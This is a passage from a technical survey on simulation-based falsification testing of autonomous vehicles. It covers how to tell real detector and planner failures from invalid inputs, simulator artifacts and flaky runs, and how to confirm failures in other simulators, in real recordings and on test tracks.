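Some recent work replaces the two extremes with a statistical description of the network's errors. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models missed detections and measurement noise this way. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a probabilistic model of perception to bound the probability of failure over a sequence of scenarios in any order. It assumes that the environment and the discretized system state fully determine how likely each perception error is. This assumption is strong for a camera, because two streets in the same category may look very different to a network.

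*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent counterpart to the region of uncertainty for object detectors. It finds where a missed object would matter by inserting a hypothetical object into the planner's list at one position after another and recording where the planned action changes. To save computation in the car, a fast detector examines a small version of the image, and a second pass at higher resolution examines only the areas where an error could change the action.

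The main example is a braking controller that calculates the deceleration needed to stop short of each object and acts on the largest value. It slows down if that value is at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s². At 12 m/s, stopping short of a stationary object d meters ahead requires a deceleration of 72/d m/s². If the car is keeping its speed, missing a stationary object in its path would change the controller's action if the object is within 72 meters. If the car is already slowing down, the missed object would have to be within about 21 meters to change the action, and if it is braking hard, no missed object would.

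The second pass also rechecks the detections that justify the current action, because one of them may be a phantom. If a correction changes the action, the sensitive area changes too, and the procedure repeats until nothing new needs checking. For this controller, Pham Cong and colleagues proved that this procedure gives the same action the car would choose after examining the whole image at the higher resolution. The proof requires that detections in a cropped area match those in the whole image and that the crops contain every object that matters. It also requires the controller to use only the largest value. If a planner added up the values for several objects, two missed objects could together change its action even though neither would alone.

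On three driving datasets, the method led to the same action as using the full high-resolution image in 97.5 to 98.7 percent of frames, with about a quarter of the pixels. Pham Cong and colleagues found that the full method corrected 87 to 92 percent of the fast detector's wrong actions. This fell to 39 to 44 percent without rechecking existing detections, and to 76 to 87 percent without the search for missed objects. In closed-loop simulations of 155 braking routes, the method produced 3.07 instances of unnecessary hard braking per run, compared with 3.97 for the full image.

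A falsifier could use the same areas to choose its scenarios. It would place pedestrians or vehicles where a miss would change the car's action, render the images and test whether the detector finds them. The results on rechecking suggest that it should also look for phantoms that trigger braking. Both searches examine one moment at a time, so the falsifier still has to test any error they find in a complete run, where the tracker may correct it before the car reacts.

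## Discarding invalid inputs and simulator artifacts

A true-state checker can confirm that a simulated run ended in a collision, but the counterexample may still be spurious if the collision depended on something that could not happen on a road. For example, a search might edit camera images of a pedestrian until the car's network misses the figure. If the figure has dissolved into colored noise, the input is invalid because no working camera would record it. If the figure has turned into a lamp post, the image is valid but the original label no longer applies, and the network is right not to detect a pedestrian. If the pedestrian looks normal but appears out of nowhere one meter ahead of the car, the failure is a simulator artifact. A tester therefore has to check whether each counterexample's input could occur, whether the expected response is still correct, and whether the simulation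 caused the failure.

### Images that lose their label

Test generators for image classifiers usually start from an image that the classifier recognizes and alter it until the classifier's output changes. They count the new output as an error, assuming the image still shows the same thing. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested this assumption on five generators. They collected 100 misclassified images per generator that started as a handwritten 5, 100 that started as a 5 on a house number and 20 that started as a pizza. They then asked 220 people recruited online, who could also answer that an image showed nothing of the kind, what the images showed. Two people judged each image, and the results exclude images on which they disagreed about validity.

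In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of images that people considered valid, and the second is the percentage of those valid images that still showed the original class.

| Generator | What it alters | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels (lighting, patches) | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels (faint noise) | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
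| Sinvad | The compressed code from which a generative model draws the image | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of a generative model | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | Not tested |

Few of Sinvad's house-number images are real failures, though most look like valid house numbers. The judges agreed on whether 74 images were valid and accepted 67 of them, but only about six still showed a 5. In most of the others, the digit had changed to another, which the classifier may well have read correctly. A tester who checked only whether the images looked like house numbers would have accepted nearly all of them.

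The 50 percent for DLFuzz is harder to explain, since faint noise can hardly turn a 5 into another digit. People probably misread many of these small, blurred pictures, some of which include neighboring digits. Such a study should include unaltered images to measure how often its judges misread those.

A driving simulator that renders its own images has an exact label for every object, but the label doesn't show whether the object is visible. Thick fog may hide a pedestrian from any camera. A collision in that fog is weak evidence about the detector, but it may still be a real failure of the planner, which should have slowed down when visibility fell to a few meters. Tools that edit recorded images, as *AutoMT* does when it adds snow, have no exact record of the altered scene and depend on the assumption that Riccio and Tonella tested.

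Newer image generators help with some subjects and not others. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search with three kinds of generative model and had 364 people judge the results. Two of these were a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by trying to fool a second network, and a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. For the larger of two step sizes in the search, the table gives the number of misclassified images, how many of them both judges considered valid, and how many of those kept their label.

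| Subject | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bears | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizzas | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

With the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of apparent failures that passed both checks ranged from 4 percent for house numbers to 86 percent for pizzas, so we can't assume that a validity rate measured on one kind of scene holds for another. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is old, and current generators may do better.

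Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across the models that larger steps reduce validity or label preservation. But when the diffusion model generated house numbers, 15 of the 66 misclassified images passed both checks with the smaller step, compared with 4 of 95 with the larger step.

### Automatic validity checks

Because human judgments are expensive, Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder is trained on the classifier's training images, so it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Each validator rejects an image if its reconstruction error exceeds a limit. DAIV sets this limit using a second collection of unrelated images, while SelfOracle sets it so that only 0.01 percent of ordinary images should be rejected.

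The two validators agreed with people on 78 percent of images, averaged over the datasets. That sounds useful, but adding up the published counts for all 914 images on which the judges agreed gives a much worse picture:

| | People: valid | People: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV accepts | 603 | 55 |
| DAIV rejects | 216 | 40 |
| SelfOracle accepts | 712 | 66 |
| SelfOracle rejects | 107 | 29 |

The validators DAIV and SelfOracle each rejected several valid images for every invalid one. DAIV agreed with people 70 percent of the time and SelfOracle 81 percent, whereas accepting every image would have agreed with them 90 percent of the time.

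The validators err because they measure resemblance to the training data, whereas people look for meaning. DeepJanus redrew the house numbers in black and white. Of the 76 images on which people agreed, they recognized a digit in 46, and both validators rejected all 46. On photographs, the validators accepted every image, including six in which people saw no real object. Their autoencoders had learned so many textures and edges from the varied training photographs that they could reconstruct almost anything.

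### Better systems fail on stranger inputs

The share of invalid reports also depends on how good the system under test is, as Riccio and Tonella showed in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020). The paper introduced DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. They applied it to a good and a poor version of each of two systems, a digit classifier and a simulated car that steers by camera.

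| System | Version | Failing inputs | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 99.1% accurate | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| Digit classifier | 84.3% accurate | 90 | 8 (9%) |
| Steering network | Trained on 30 additional types of road | 142 | 141 (99%) |
| Steering network | Trained on one winding road | 229 | 173 (76%) |

A digit counted as invalid if a person didn't read it as the original digit, so the invalid digits include some that had turned into other digits. A road counted as invalid if it had a bend with a radius below 47 feet, the minimum that American road-design guidelines recommend at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. The better car's only failure on a valid road was in a bend with a radius less than half a foot above that minimum.

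This is probably because a better system handles most ordinary inputs, which leaves only extreme ones for the search to find. Each successful repair may lower the precision of the next search, even if the checker and search method stay the same.

### Rules that describe invalid regions

For a system with numerical inputs, a tester can discard a whole region of scenarios at once. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) learn simple rules that predict which inputs will fail, then have a person decide whether a rule describes a defect or an unreasonable test.

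Their method first runs a set of random inputs, then adds more inputs with the rarer outcome so that passes and failures are roughly balanced. Several surrogate models then learn to predict how clearly each input passes or fails. For each new input, the method uses the prediction of the currently most accurate surrogate. If the predicted verdict would hold even after allowing for that model's error, the method skips the simulation. Otherwise it runs the simulation and retrains the surrogates on the result. Finally, it derives if-then rules from all the labeled inputs.

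One test case was an aircraft autopilot that had to reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. The method learned a rule that the autopilot fails if the nose points down (pitch wheel at −28 or lower) and the aircraft has hardly any power (throttle at 0.1 or lower) throughout the first 300 seconds. Jodat and colleagues classified these failures as spurious after checking the aircraft's handbook, which tells pilots to raise the nose and open the throttle to climb. A second rule, for a system that manages network traffic, described loads that no configuration could carry, and an expert confirmed it.

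On average, the rules predicted the outcome correctly for 83 percent of inputs, with a precision of 72 percent and a detection rate of 88 percent. These figures measure how well the rules predict failure, not how well they identify spurious failures. A rule such as "if the pedestrian wears dark clothes and the street is unlit, the test fails" might be just as accurate, but it describes a dangerous defect. Only the handbook or the expert can distinguish a spurious failure from a real one. At 72 percent precision, more than a quarter of the inputs predicted to fail would pass, so discarding a region based on a rule also removes some useful tests.

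### Collisions caused by replayed traffic

An ordinary scenario can still end in a collision that the simulator caused. In *AETHER*, for example, replayed vehicles drove into the tested car. The paper separates these collisions from the others with a rule that puts the tested car at fault unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. *AETHER* then reruns each episode from the same starting state with reactive traffic. A reactive vehicle follows its recorded path and speed, brakes when something blocks the way, and later catches up with its recorded timetable.

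| Planner | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All (656 pairs of episodes) | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

The drop in not-at-fault collisions is far too large to be due to chance. The rise in at-fault collisions is 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −2 to +10, so it may be due to chance. *AETHER* states in its abstract that replay under-counts the collisions a car causes itself, but these results are not enough to confirm or refute that.

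A fault rule can also filter out a real defect. If the car brakes hard for the painted figure and the car behind hits it, the rule assigns fault to the car behind. This was uncommon in *AETHER*, where 98 percent of the not-at-fault collisions under replay were rear-end collisions but only 6 percent followed braking harder than 4 m/s². A tester should keep that 6 percent for a separate test of needless braking. Reactive traffic may hide the same defect if the simulated drivers brake more reliably than people do, and *AETHER* did not compare them with real drivers.

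Poor images can also cause spurious counterexamples. *AETHER* builds its scenes from recorded camera and laser data, so the images get worse as the tested car moves away from the recorded path. It measures how far the car can move sideways before the planner's detector loses more than a tenth of its accuracy, which was 3 meters for UniAD and 2 meters for VAD. A time step counts as trusted if the car is within this distance of the recorded path and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded one.

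With reactive traffic, 64 percent of the at-fault collisions happened in a trusted step. The other 36 percent are unresolved rather than spurious, since the planner might also have crashed with perfect images. The share in trusted steps depends on the chosen limits. For VAD, it falls from 51 to 35 percent when the heading limit is lowered from 10 degrees to 5. *AETHER* could not read out the detections of TransFuser and GaussianFusion, so it used UniAD's distance for them as a guess.

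### Events from generative simulators

Some simulators generate traffic or camera images with a learned model while the car drives, which creates more ways for a run to go wrong. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose labeling every event before counting it as evidence:

| Label | Meaning | Counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid failure | A plausible, repeatable failure of the driving system | Yes |
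| Valid safety-critical event | A plausible high-risk event without a confirmed failure | Yes |
| Valid safe run | A plausible run without danger | Yes, for coverage |
| Duplicate | A repeat of a known failure | Once |
| Conditioning failure | The simulator did not produce the requested conditions | No |
| Artifact or invalid | The generator, map, simulator or vehicle physics caused the outcome | No |

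A conditioning failure occurs, for example, if the tester requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets a daytime scene with only vehicles. Incomplete runs also need a separate count. When Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs from the DriveArena simulator, 56 were only partly completed. In one group of 15 requests, the simulator wrote output files although the planner had never responded, so those files provide no evidence about the planner.

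They also labeled 1,219 events from another simulator, TeraSim, and found 230 valid failures, 299 valid safety-critical events and 690 artifacts (57 percent). By type, 230 of the events were collisions and 989 were hard braking. Since 299 and 690 total 989, the artifacts were probably all hard braking, such as an emergency stop where two pieces of the map don't connect. A falsifier that searched this simulator for collisions might have returned no artifacts, while one that searched for hard braking would have had a precision of about 30 percent.

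Cui and colleagues then compared ways of choosing 100 of these events for closer study. Their own selector gives each event a score:

score = risk + realism + new coverage − redundancy − artifact risk

Each term has an adjustable weight. Coverage measures how much of the range of road conditions, interactions and failure types the chosen events include. Precision here is the number of valid failures divided by the total number of valid failures and artifacts.

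| Selection by | Valid failures | Artifacts | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 17 | 58 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Risk only | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| *WM-Cov* | 99 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Choosing by risk alone was just as precise, so on these events the advantage of *WM-Cov* is its broader coverage. Risk alone was less precise on artificial pools to which Cui and colleagues added dangerous-looking artifacts. As the share of artifacts in the pool rose from 10 to 55 percent, the number of artifacts among the 100 riskiest events rose from about 26 to 67, while *WM-Cov* selected none.

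That perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the artifact score in the formula comes from the same labeling scheme that is later used to judge whether a selected event is an artifact. A selector that heavily penalizes labeled artifacts will avoid them. A fair test would calculate the scores without the labels and have independent people judge the selected events.

The labels are also uncertain. When Cui and colleagues reviewed 141 events themselves, the exact label matched in only 41.1 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.281. Most disagreements were about duplicates, and the labels for artifacts matched completely. Testers can therefore trust the count of artifacts more than the count of distinct failures, which matters if they use the count of distinct failures to decide when to stop testing.

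### Sorting the reports

The cheapest order is to run automatic checks on every report and leave the expensive ones for whatever remains.

| Step | Check | What it finds | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the requested conditions occur, did the planner respond at every step, and did objects move continuously? | Incomplete runs, conditioning failures, map errors, objects that appear from nowhere | A script reads the log |
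| 2 | Are the scenario's parameters within written limits? | Impossible roads, speeds or control settings | A script, once someone has written the limits |
| 3 | Is the scenario nearly identical to an earlier one? | Duplicates | A script |
| 4 | Who hit whom, and could the other vehicle react? | Likely replay artifacts | A script |
| 5 | Does the collision recur with reactive traffic and the same starting state? | Replay artifacts | One simulation |
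| 6 | Do two people, who don't know the verdict, recognize the scene and the expected response? | Invalid images, lost labels | Several minutes of work |
| 7 | Does the failure recur in another simulator or on a track? | Defects of this particular simulator | Hours or more |

Step 4 should only determine which reports go to step 5, because the fault rule can excuse needless braking. On the images from Riccio and Tonella's study, an autoencoder would have been a poor substitute for step 6, but it could still help people choose which images to look at first.

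This filtering can discard rare but valid conditions because they look like invalid ones. An overturned truck lying across a highway is unlike the training images, may fall outside the written limits and could look like a rendering error to a hurried reviewer. Yet it is a real hazard, and a network is especially likely to miss it because it is unfamiliar. The limits in step 2 should therefore describe the conditions in which the car will operate, not the data it was trained on. Even a sensible standard can be too narrow. For example, a car may meet older roads with tighter bends than road-design guidelines recommend.

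The checks can reject real hazards, so the tester should store each rejected report with the reason for its rejection and regularly label a random sample of them. Suppose the checks reject 1,000 reports, and three in a sample of 100 are real hazards. The tester would then estimate that 30 of the 1,000 are real, with a 95 percent interval from about 10 to 85. If all three involve large objects lying on the road, one of the checks is probably rejecting that whole category, and the tester should correct it and sort the affected reports again.

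Even correctly rejected inputs can show where a system needs protection. Jodat and colleagues note that operator mistakes and faulty sensors can produce invalid inputs in real use. For example, the autopilot rule could be used to warn a pilot who tries to climb with the nose down and the throttle nearly closed.

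## Repeating a failure in another simulator, on real data and on a track

A failure that passes all the automatic checks may still depend on how one simulator draws a pedestrian or models a tire. To find out, testers can repeat the scenario in a second simulator, look for recordings of similar situations on real roads, or stage the scenario on a test track. They should first repeat the run in the original simulator, because some failures do not recur even there.

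### Repeating the run in the same simulator

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports random tests that were each run several times, in five combinations of simulator and driving system. It calls a test soft flaky if its score varies between runs and hard flaky if its verdict changes. The share of hard flaky tests ranged from 1 to 74 percent. In one CARLA scene, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another, and both runs looked realistic. In another scene, the first run was normal, but in the fifth the car left the road, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building.

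One likely cause of differences between runs is that the game engines behind many simulators do several calculations in parallel, and these can finish in a different order each time. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation in CARLA between runs with identical starting conditions. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin reran a benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes and found that 43.6 percent of the scenarios were flaky. The requirement to avoid hitting other vehicles was among the most affected. In a simpler simulator, MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, although the driving system and the scenarios were also different. Fixing the random seed removes variation that a simulator adds on purpose, such as unpredictable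 drivers, but not variation from parallel processing.

A failure that recurs only sometimes may still be real. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied an elevator controller that makes random choices while optimizing and a robot arm whose policy converts random noise into movements. Both systems would vary in real use too. If the timing of a car's own software makes it hit a pedestrian in one run out of five, the car is dangerous. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes a dataset that leaves out flaky tests, which were 1 to 5 percent of the total. A falsification team that left out flaky failures could discard real hazards.

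Recording how often each failure recurs is better than requiring it to recur in every rerun. The original run should not count, because the falsifier selected it for its low score. Five failures in five reruns give a Wilson interval of 57 to 100 percent for the true failure rate. Requiring five out of five is also strict, since a scenario that fails 80 percent of the time will fail all five reruns only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

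Reruns also affect how many failures a search finds. When Amini and colleagues kept the lowest score from several runs of each test, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs. A scenario that fails in 10 percent of runs has a 65 percent chance of failing at least once in ten runs. Two searches are therefore comparable only if they rerun each test the same number of times.

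Shortening a test can make its failure easier to reproduce. Delta debugging removes parts of a test and keeps each removal if the failure still occurs. Valle and colleagues adapted it to flaky systems by running the shortened tests repeatedly and comparing the results statistically. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. They also have fewer parts to rebuild in another simulator or on a track.

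### Searching in two simulators at once

A failure may recur in every rerun because the simulator makes the same rendering or physics error each time. A second simulator can reveal this, but a high overall rate of agreement between simulators is little evidence that they agree on failures. In *SimFusion*, the fast and the more faithful simulators gave the same result on 78.5 percent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 percent for another, but nearly all of these were safe runs. Both simulators produced a failure in only 1.7 percent of scenarios, and fewer than one in ten failures from the fast simulators recurred in the more faithful ones.

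The second simulator also has to include the part of the system that failed. One of the fast simulators supplies exact obstacle positions instead of simulated laser data, so it cannot reproduce a failure to detect an obstacle. A tester who used it to confirm such failures would dismiss real ones as spurious.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, present MultiSim, which runs every scenario in two or more simulators during the search. They tested systems that keep a car in its lane. Each road has five segments with an angle and a length, which gives ten search parameters. A road's score in one simulator is the car's largest distance from the center of the lane, and the car fails if this exceeds 2.2 meters. With two simulators, the search works as follows:

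1. Generate 20 random roads and simulate each one in both simulators.
2. Give each road four scores: the deviation in simulator A, the deviation in simulator B, the difference between them, and the distance from roads already tested.
3. Choose parents by these scores, swap segments between them, and change some angles and lengths.
4. Simulate and score the new roads, keep the best, and replace some of the others with random roads.
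5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until time runs out, then report the roads on which the car failed in both simulators.

The search favors large deviations, small differences and unfamiliar roads. It does not add the scores together. One road outranks another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Three invented roads show the effect, leaving aside the score for unfamiliarity:

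| | Deviation in A (m) | Deviation in B (m) | Difference (m) | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 | No |
| Road 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Road 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | No |

None of these roads outranks another, so the search can keep all three as parents. A search in simulator A alone would rank road 1 first, and a search for agreement alone would rank road 3 first, although the car drives well there.

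Sorokin and colleagues tested three neural networks. DAVE-2 is a convolutional network that converts a camera image into a steering command, ViT does the same with a transformer, and TCP combines the image with planned waypoints. The simulators were BeamNG, in which vehicle bodies can deform, and Udacity and Donkey, which treat them as rigid. They reran a sample of the reported failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if it recurred every time.

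On average, 70 percent of MultiSim's sampled failures were valid, compared with 65 percent for an older method and 47 percent for searches in one simulator. The older method runs a separate search in each of two simulators, repeats each search's tests in the other simulator and merges the results. Part of the gap between MultiSim and the single-simulator searches comes from the check itself. A failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in all ten runs across two new simulators, while a failure from MultiSim had to recur in all five runs in one new simulator. A road that produces a failure 95 percent of the time in every simulator would pass the ten-run check 60 percent of the time and the five-run check 77 percent of the time.

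The choice of simulators mattered more than these averages show. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99 percent of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98 percent for ViT, but only about 26 percent for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, the share was 80 percent for TCP and 55 percent for DAVE-2. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the simulators in the first pair differ mainly in physics and those in the second mainly in rendering, so the best pair depends on how the system tends to fail, which a team testing a new system may not know in advance.

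A search with a higher share of valid failures also does not always find more of them. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators, along with many invalid ones. The searches took about 1,395 hours of computing, while validating more than 6,000 failing tests took just over 25 hours. A team can therefore search in one simulator and rerun only the reported failures in another. For TCP, however, the two best pairs found more valid failures than any single simulator.

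### Why agreement is not proof

Two simulators can share a flaw. Udacity and Donkey, for example, both run on the Unity game engine. If two simulators draw a pedestrian in dark clothes as a flat black shape, a detector may miss the pedestrian in both but still recognize a real person in dark clothes.

Even when simulators agree on a failure, the test may be unreasonable. A bend too tight for any car produces a failure in every simulator, so a search that rewards agreement may favor such bends. MultiSim limits the angle between road segments, but this helps only if the limit reflects real roads.

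Conversely, a real failure may appear in only one simulator. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car in the Udacity simulator could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators. If the real car has the same limitation, a failure that occurs only in Udacity is real. Simulators also often disagree near the border between passing and failing, where a small difference in physics can change the verdict. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict disagreements, and in a DAVE-2 run they inspected, it predicted them between the failing and the passing roads. The tester should therefore look for other evidence before calling a failure spurious because it appears in only one simulator.

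### Finding the scenario in real recordings

Recordings from real roads can show whether a perception error occurs with real sensor data, if the tester can find recordings that match the simulated scenario. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (*Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, 2021) search for them with the program that describes that scenario. The program is written in Scenic, a language that describes scenes using ranges of values, such as "a car 4 to 10 meters ahead of the test car and not in an intersection".

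The search reads the labels of each recorded image, which give the type, position and heading of every object. An image matches if the tester can pair each object in the program with a different labeled object so that the program could have generated all the recorded values. The image may contain additional objects, and the search ignores any property that the labels or the program leave out. For the example with two cars, the algorithm takes these steps:

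1. Sort the quantities so that each depends only on earlier ones: the test car's position, its heading, the other car's position and its heading.
2. Choose which labeled objects to treat as the two cars.
3. Use a constraint solver to test whether the program allows the recorded value of the first quantity. If it does, fix the quantity at that value and test the next one.
4. If the program does not allow a value, try another pairing, and skip all pairings that include the same failed choice.
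5. Once every quantity fits, check the remaining condition, that the other car is not in an intersection.

Testing one quantity at a time keeps each problem small enough for the solver. Kim and colleagues compared the algorithm with three people on 700 images from nuScenes, each with at most four objects. In the table, an image counts as chosen by the people only if all three chose it.

| Scenario | Matches found by people | Matches found by the algorithm |
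|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing in an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Test car driving against traffic near another vehicle | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on and 20 more. Twelve of the extra images were correct matches that the people had missed. The other eight were wrong because of errors in the labels, such as a pedestrian recorded in the intersection whom the image showed on the sidewalk. The algorithm took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario, while each person needed about an hour for all five, so using it reduced the human work but not the total time.

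Because a single image cannot show a lane change, *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to sequences. It converts each object's behavior into a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. A sequence matches if, over a chosen number of consecutive steps, every object's state machine allows its recorded behavior. In the paper's example, a car follows its lane until it is within some distance, between 1 and 15 meters, of a stationary car, and then changes lanes.

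| Time step | Distance (m) | Behavior the program allows | Recorded behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Follow lane | Follow lane |
| 1 | 14 | Follow or change lane | Follow lane |
| 2 | 10 | Follow or change lane | Change lane |
| 3 | 6.0 | Follow or change lane | Change lane |
| 4 | 1.4 | Follow or change lane | Follow lane |

All five steps fit, so the recording matches. If the recorded car had changed lanes at 20 meters, no state would have fitted the first step, and the algorithm would have tried another stretch of the recording or another pairing of objects.

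The algorithm was right about 80 percent of the 20 videos, compared with 60 percent for GPT-4o and 45 percent for Claude 3.5. The language models had a harder task because they received only the images and had to identify the objects themselves. Both models are now old. The algorithm's mistakes again came from the labels. A neural network had supplied the behavior labels, and it labeled one car's left turn partly as a right turn. The method also slows down quickly as objects are added. Eight objects allow 40,320 pairings, and searching them exceeded the ten-second limit.

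The tester can then run the car's detector on the matching recordings. If the detector misses the same kind of object as in the simulator, the perception error is real. But the recorded car does not respond to the software under test, so this test does not show whether the error would cause a collision. A correct detection is weaker evidence than a miss, because the labels used to find the recordings may leave out what caused the failure. The nuScenes labels used in the 2021 experiment do not include clothing, so a search for the pedestrian in dark clothes would also return pedestrians in light clothes.

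An empty result means no labeled recording fits the program. The situation may be rare, the program may be too narrow, or the labels may be wrong. A situation could occur in up to 0.5 percent of similar images and still have no match in a set of 700, and that rate would be high for a hazard. An empty result is a reason to collect more data or widen the program's ranges, but not to call the failure spurious.

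### Staging the scenario on a track

A track test includes the real car, its sensors and its reactions. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a Lincoln sedan running the Apollo driving system at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The falsification toolkit VerifAI ran 1,294 versions of the scenario in a digital copy of the site. About 2 percent of the runs violated the requirement that the centers of the car and the pedestrian always stay more than 2.5 meters apart.

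Fremont and colleagues chose seven of these tests for the track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but had parameters close to those of unsafe tests, and two had been clearly safe.

| Result in simulation | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Track runs | Violations on the track | Smallest distances on the track (m) |
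|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, test F1 | 2.23 | 4 | 2 | 2.06–6.19 |
| Unsafe, test F2 | 1.91 | 4 | 3 | 1.58–3.24 |
| Marginally safe, test M1 | 4.05 | 2 | 0 | 7.20–7.89 |
| Marginally safe, test M2 | 4.78 | 5 | 0 | 3.40–14.38 |
| Marginally safe, test M3 | 5.85 | 3 | 1 | 1.94–6.36 |
| Clearly safe, test S1 | 5.45 | 3 | 0 | 2.79–8.50 |
| Clearly safe, test S2 | 5.95 | 2 | 0 | 6.36–9.00 |

According to the study's abstract, 62.5 percent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3 percent of the safe ones were also safe there. These are percentages of runs (5 of 8 and 14 of 15), not of distinct scenarios. Their 95 percent Wilson intervals are 31 to 86 percent and 70 to 99 percent. These intervals are too narrow, because repeated runs of one scenario are not independent and the eight runs of unsafe cases came from two scenarios. Both scenarios came from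 the same cluster of similar failures, since the track equipment could not easily reproduce the others.

The simulation was still informative. If the runs were independent, a difference as large as 5 of 8 versus 1 of 15 would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But the 93.3 percent does not show that simulation misses few hazards. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,268 tests that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track, simulation would have missed about 85 unsafe tests, far more than the 26 or so it found. The true number is probably lower, because the only violation among the safe tests came from a marginal one. The clearly safe tests had no violations, but they accounted for only five runs.

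A violation was also not always a near miss, because the car's side is 0.95 meters from its center and a pedestrian about a meter and a half from that side could cause a violation. Only one of the 23 runs ended in a collision. In that run, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy paused, and hit it. A replay of the logs showed that the perception software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

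Fremont and colleagues re-created four track runs in the simulator, five times each, to measure the gap between simulation and track. After aligning the paths in time, they found that the real and simulated cars were on average 0.9 to 1.4 meters apart, while repeated simulations differed by 0.2 to 0.4 meters. Possible reasons for the gap between the real and simulated cars include the hand-triggered dummy, a slight uphill slope and differences in the laser data. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation between simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

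### Costs and remaining errors

These methods take anywhere from a few minutes of computing to a day's work for a whole team, and none of them removes all the spurious reports.

| Method | Main cost | Spurious reports that remain | Real failures it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning in the same simulator | A few simulations per report | Any error the simulator makes every time | Failures caused by the car's own random timing |
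| Second simulator | Building and aligning every scenario twice | Shared flaws, unreasonable scenarios, errors of a learned checker used in both | Failures that only one simulator models correctly |
| Searching recordings | Labeled data and a scenario program | Collisions that follow from a real perception error only in simulation | Failures whose cause is missing from the labels |
| Track test | Eight people for a day, for about 25 runs | Unreasonable scenarios, errors caused by the dummy | Failures that the equipment cannot reproduce or that occur rarely |

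A learned checker that mistakes a painted figure for a person can make the same mistake in a second simulator, but on a track the team can see that the car hit nobody. If no car could have avoided a collision, a track test will not reveal this, because the car will hit the dummy there too.

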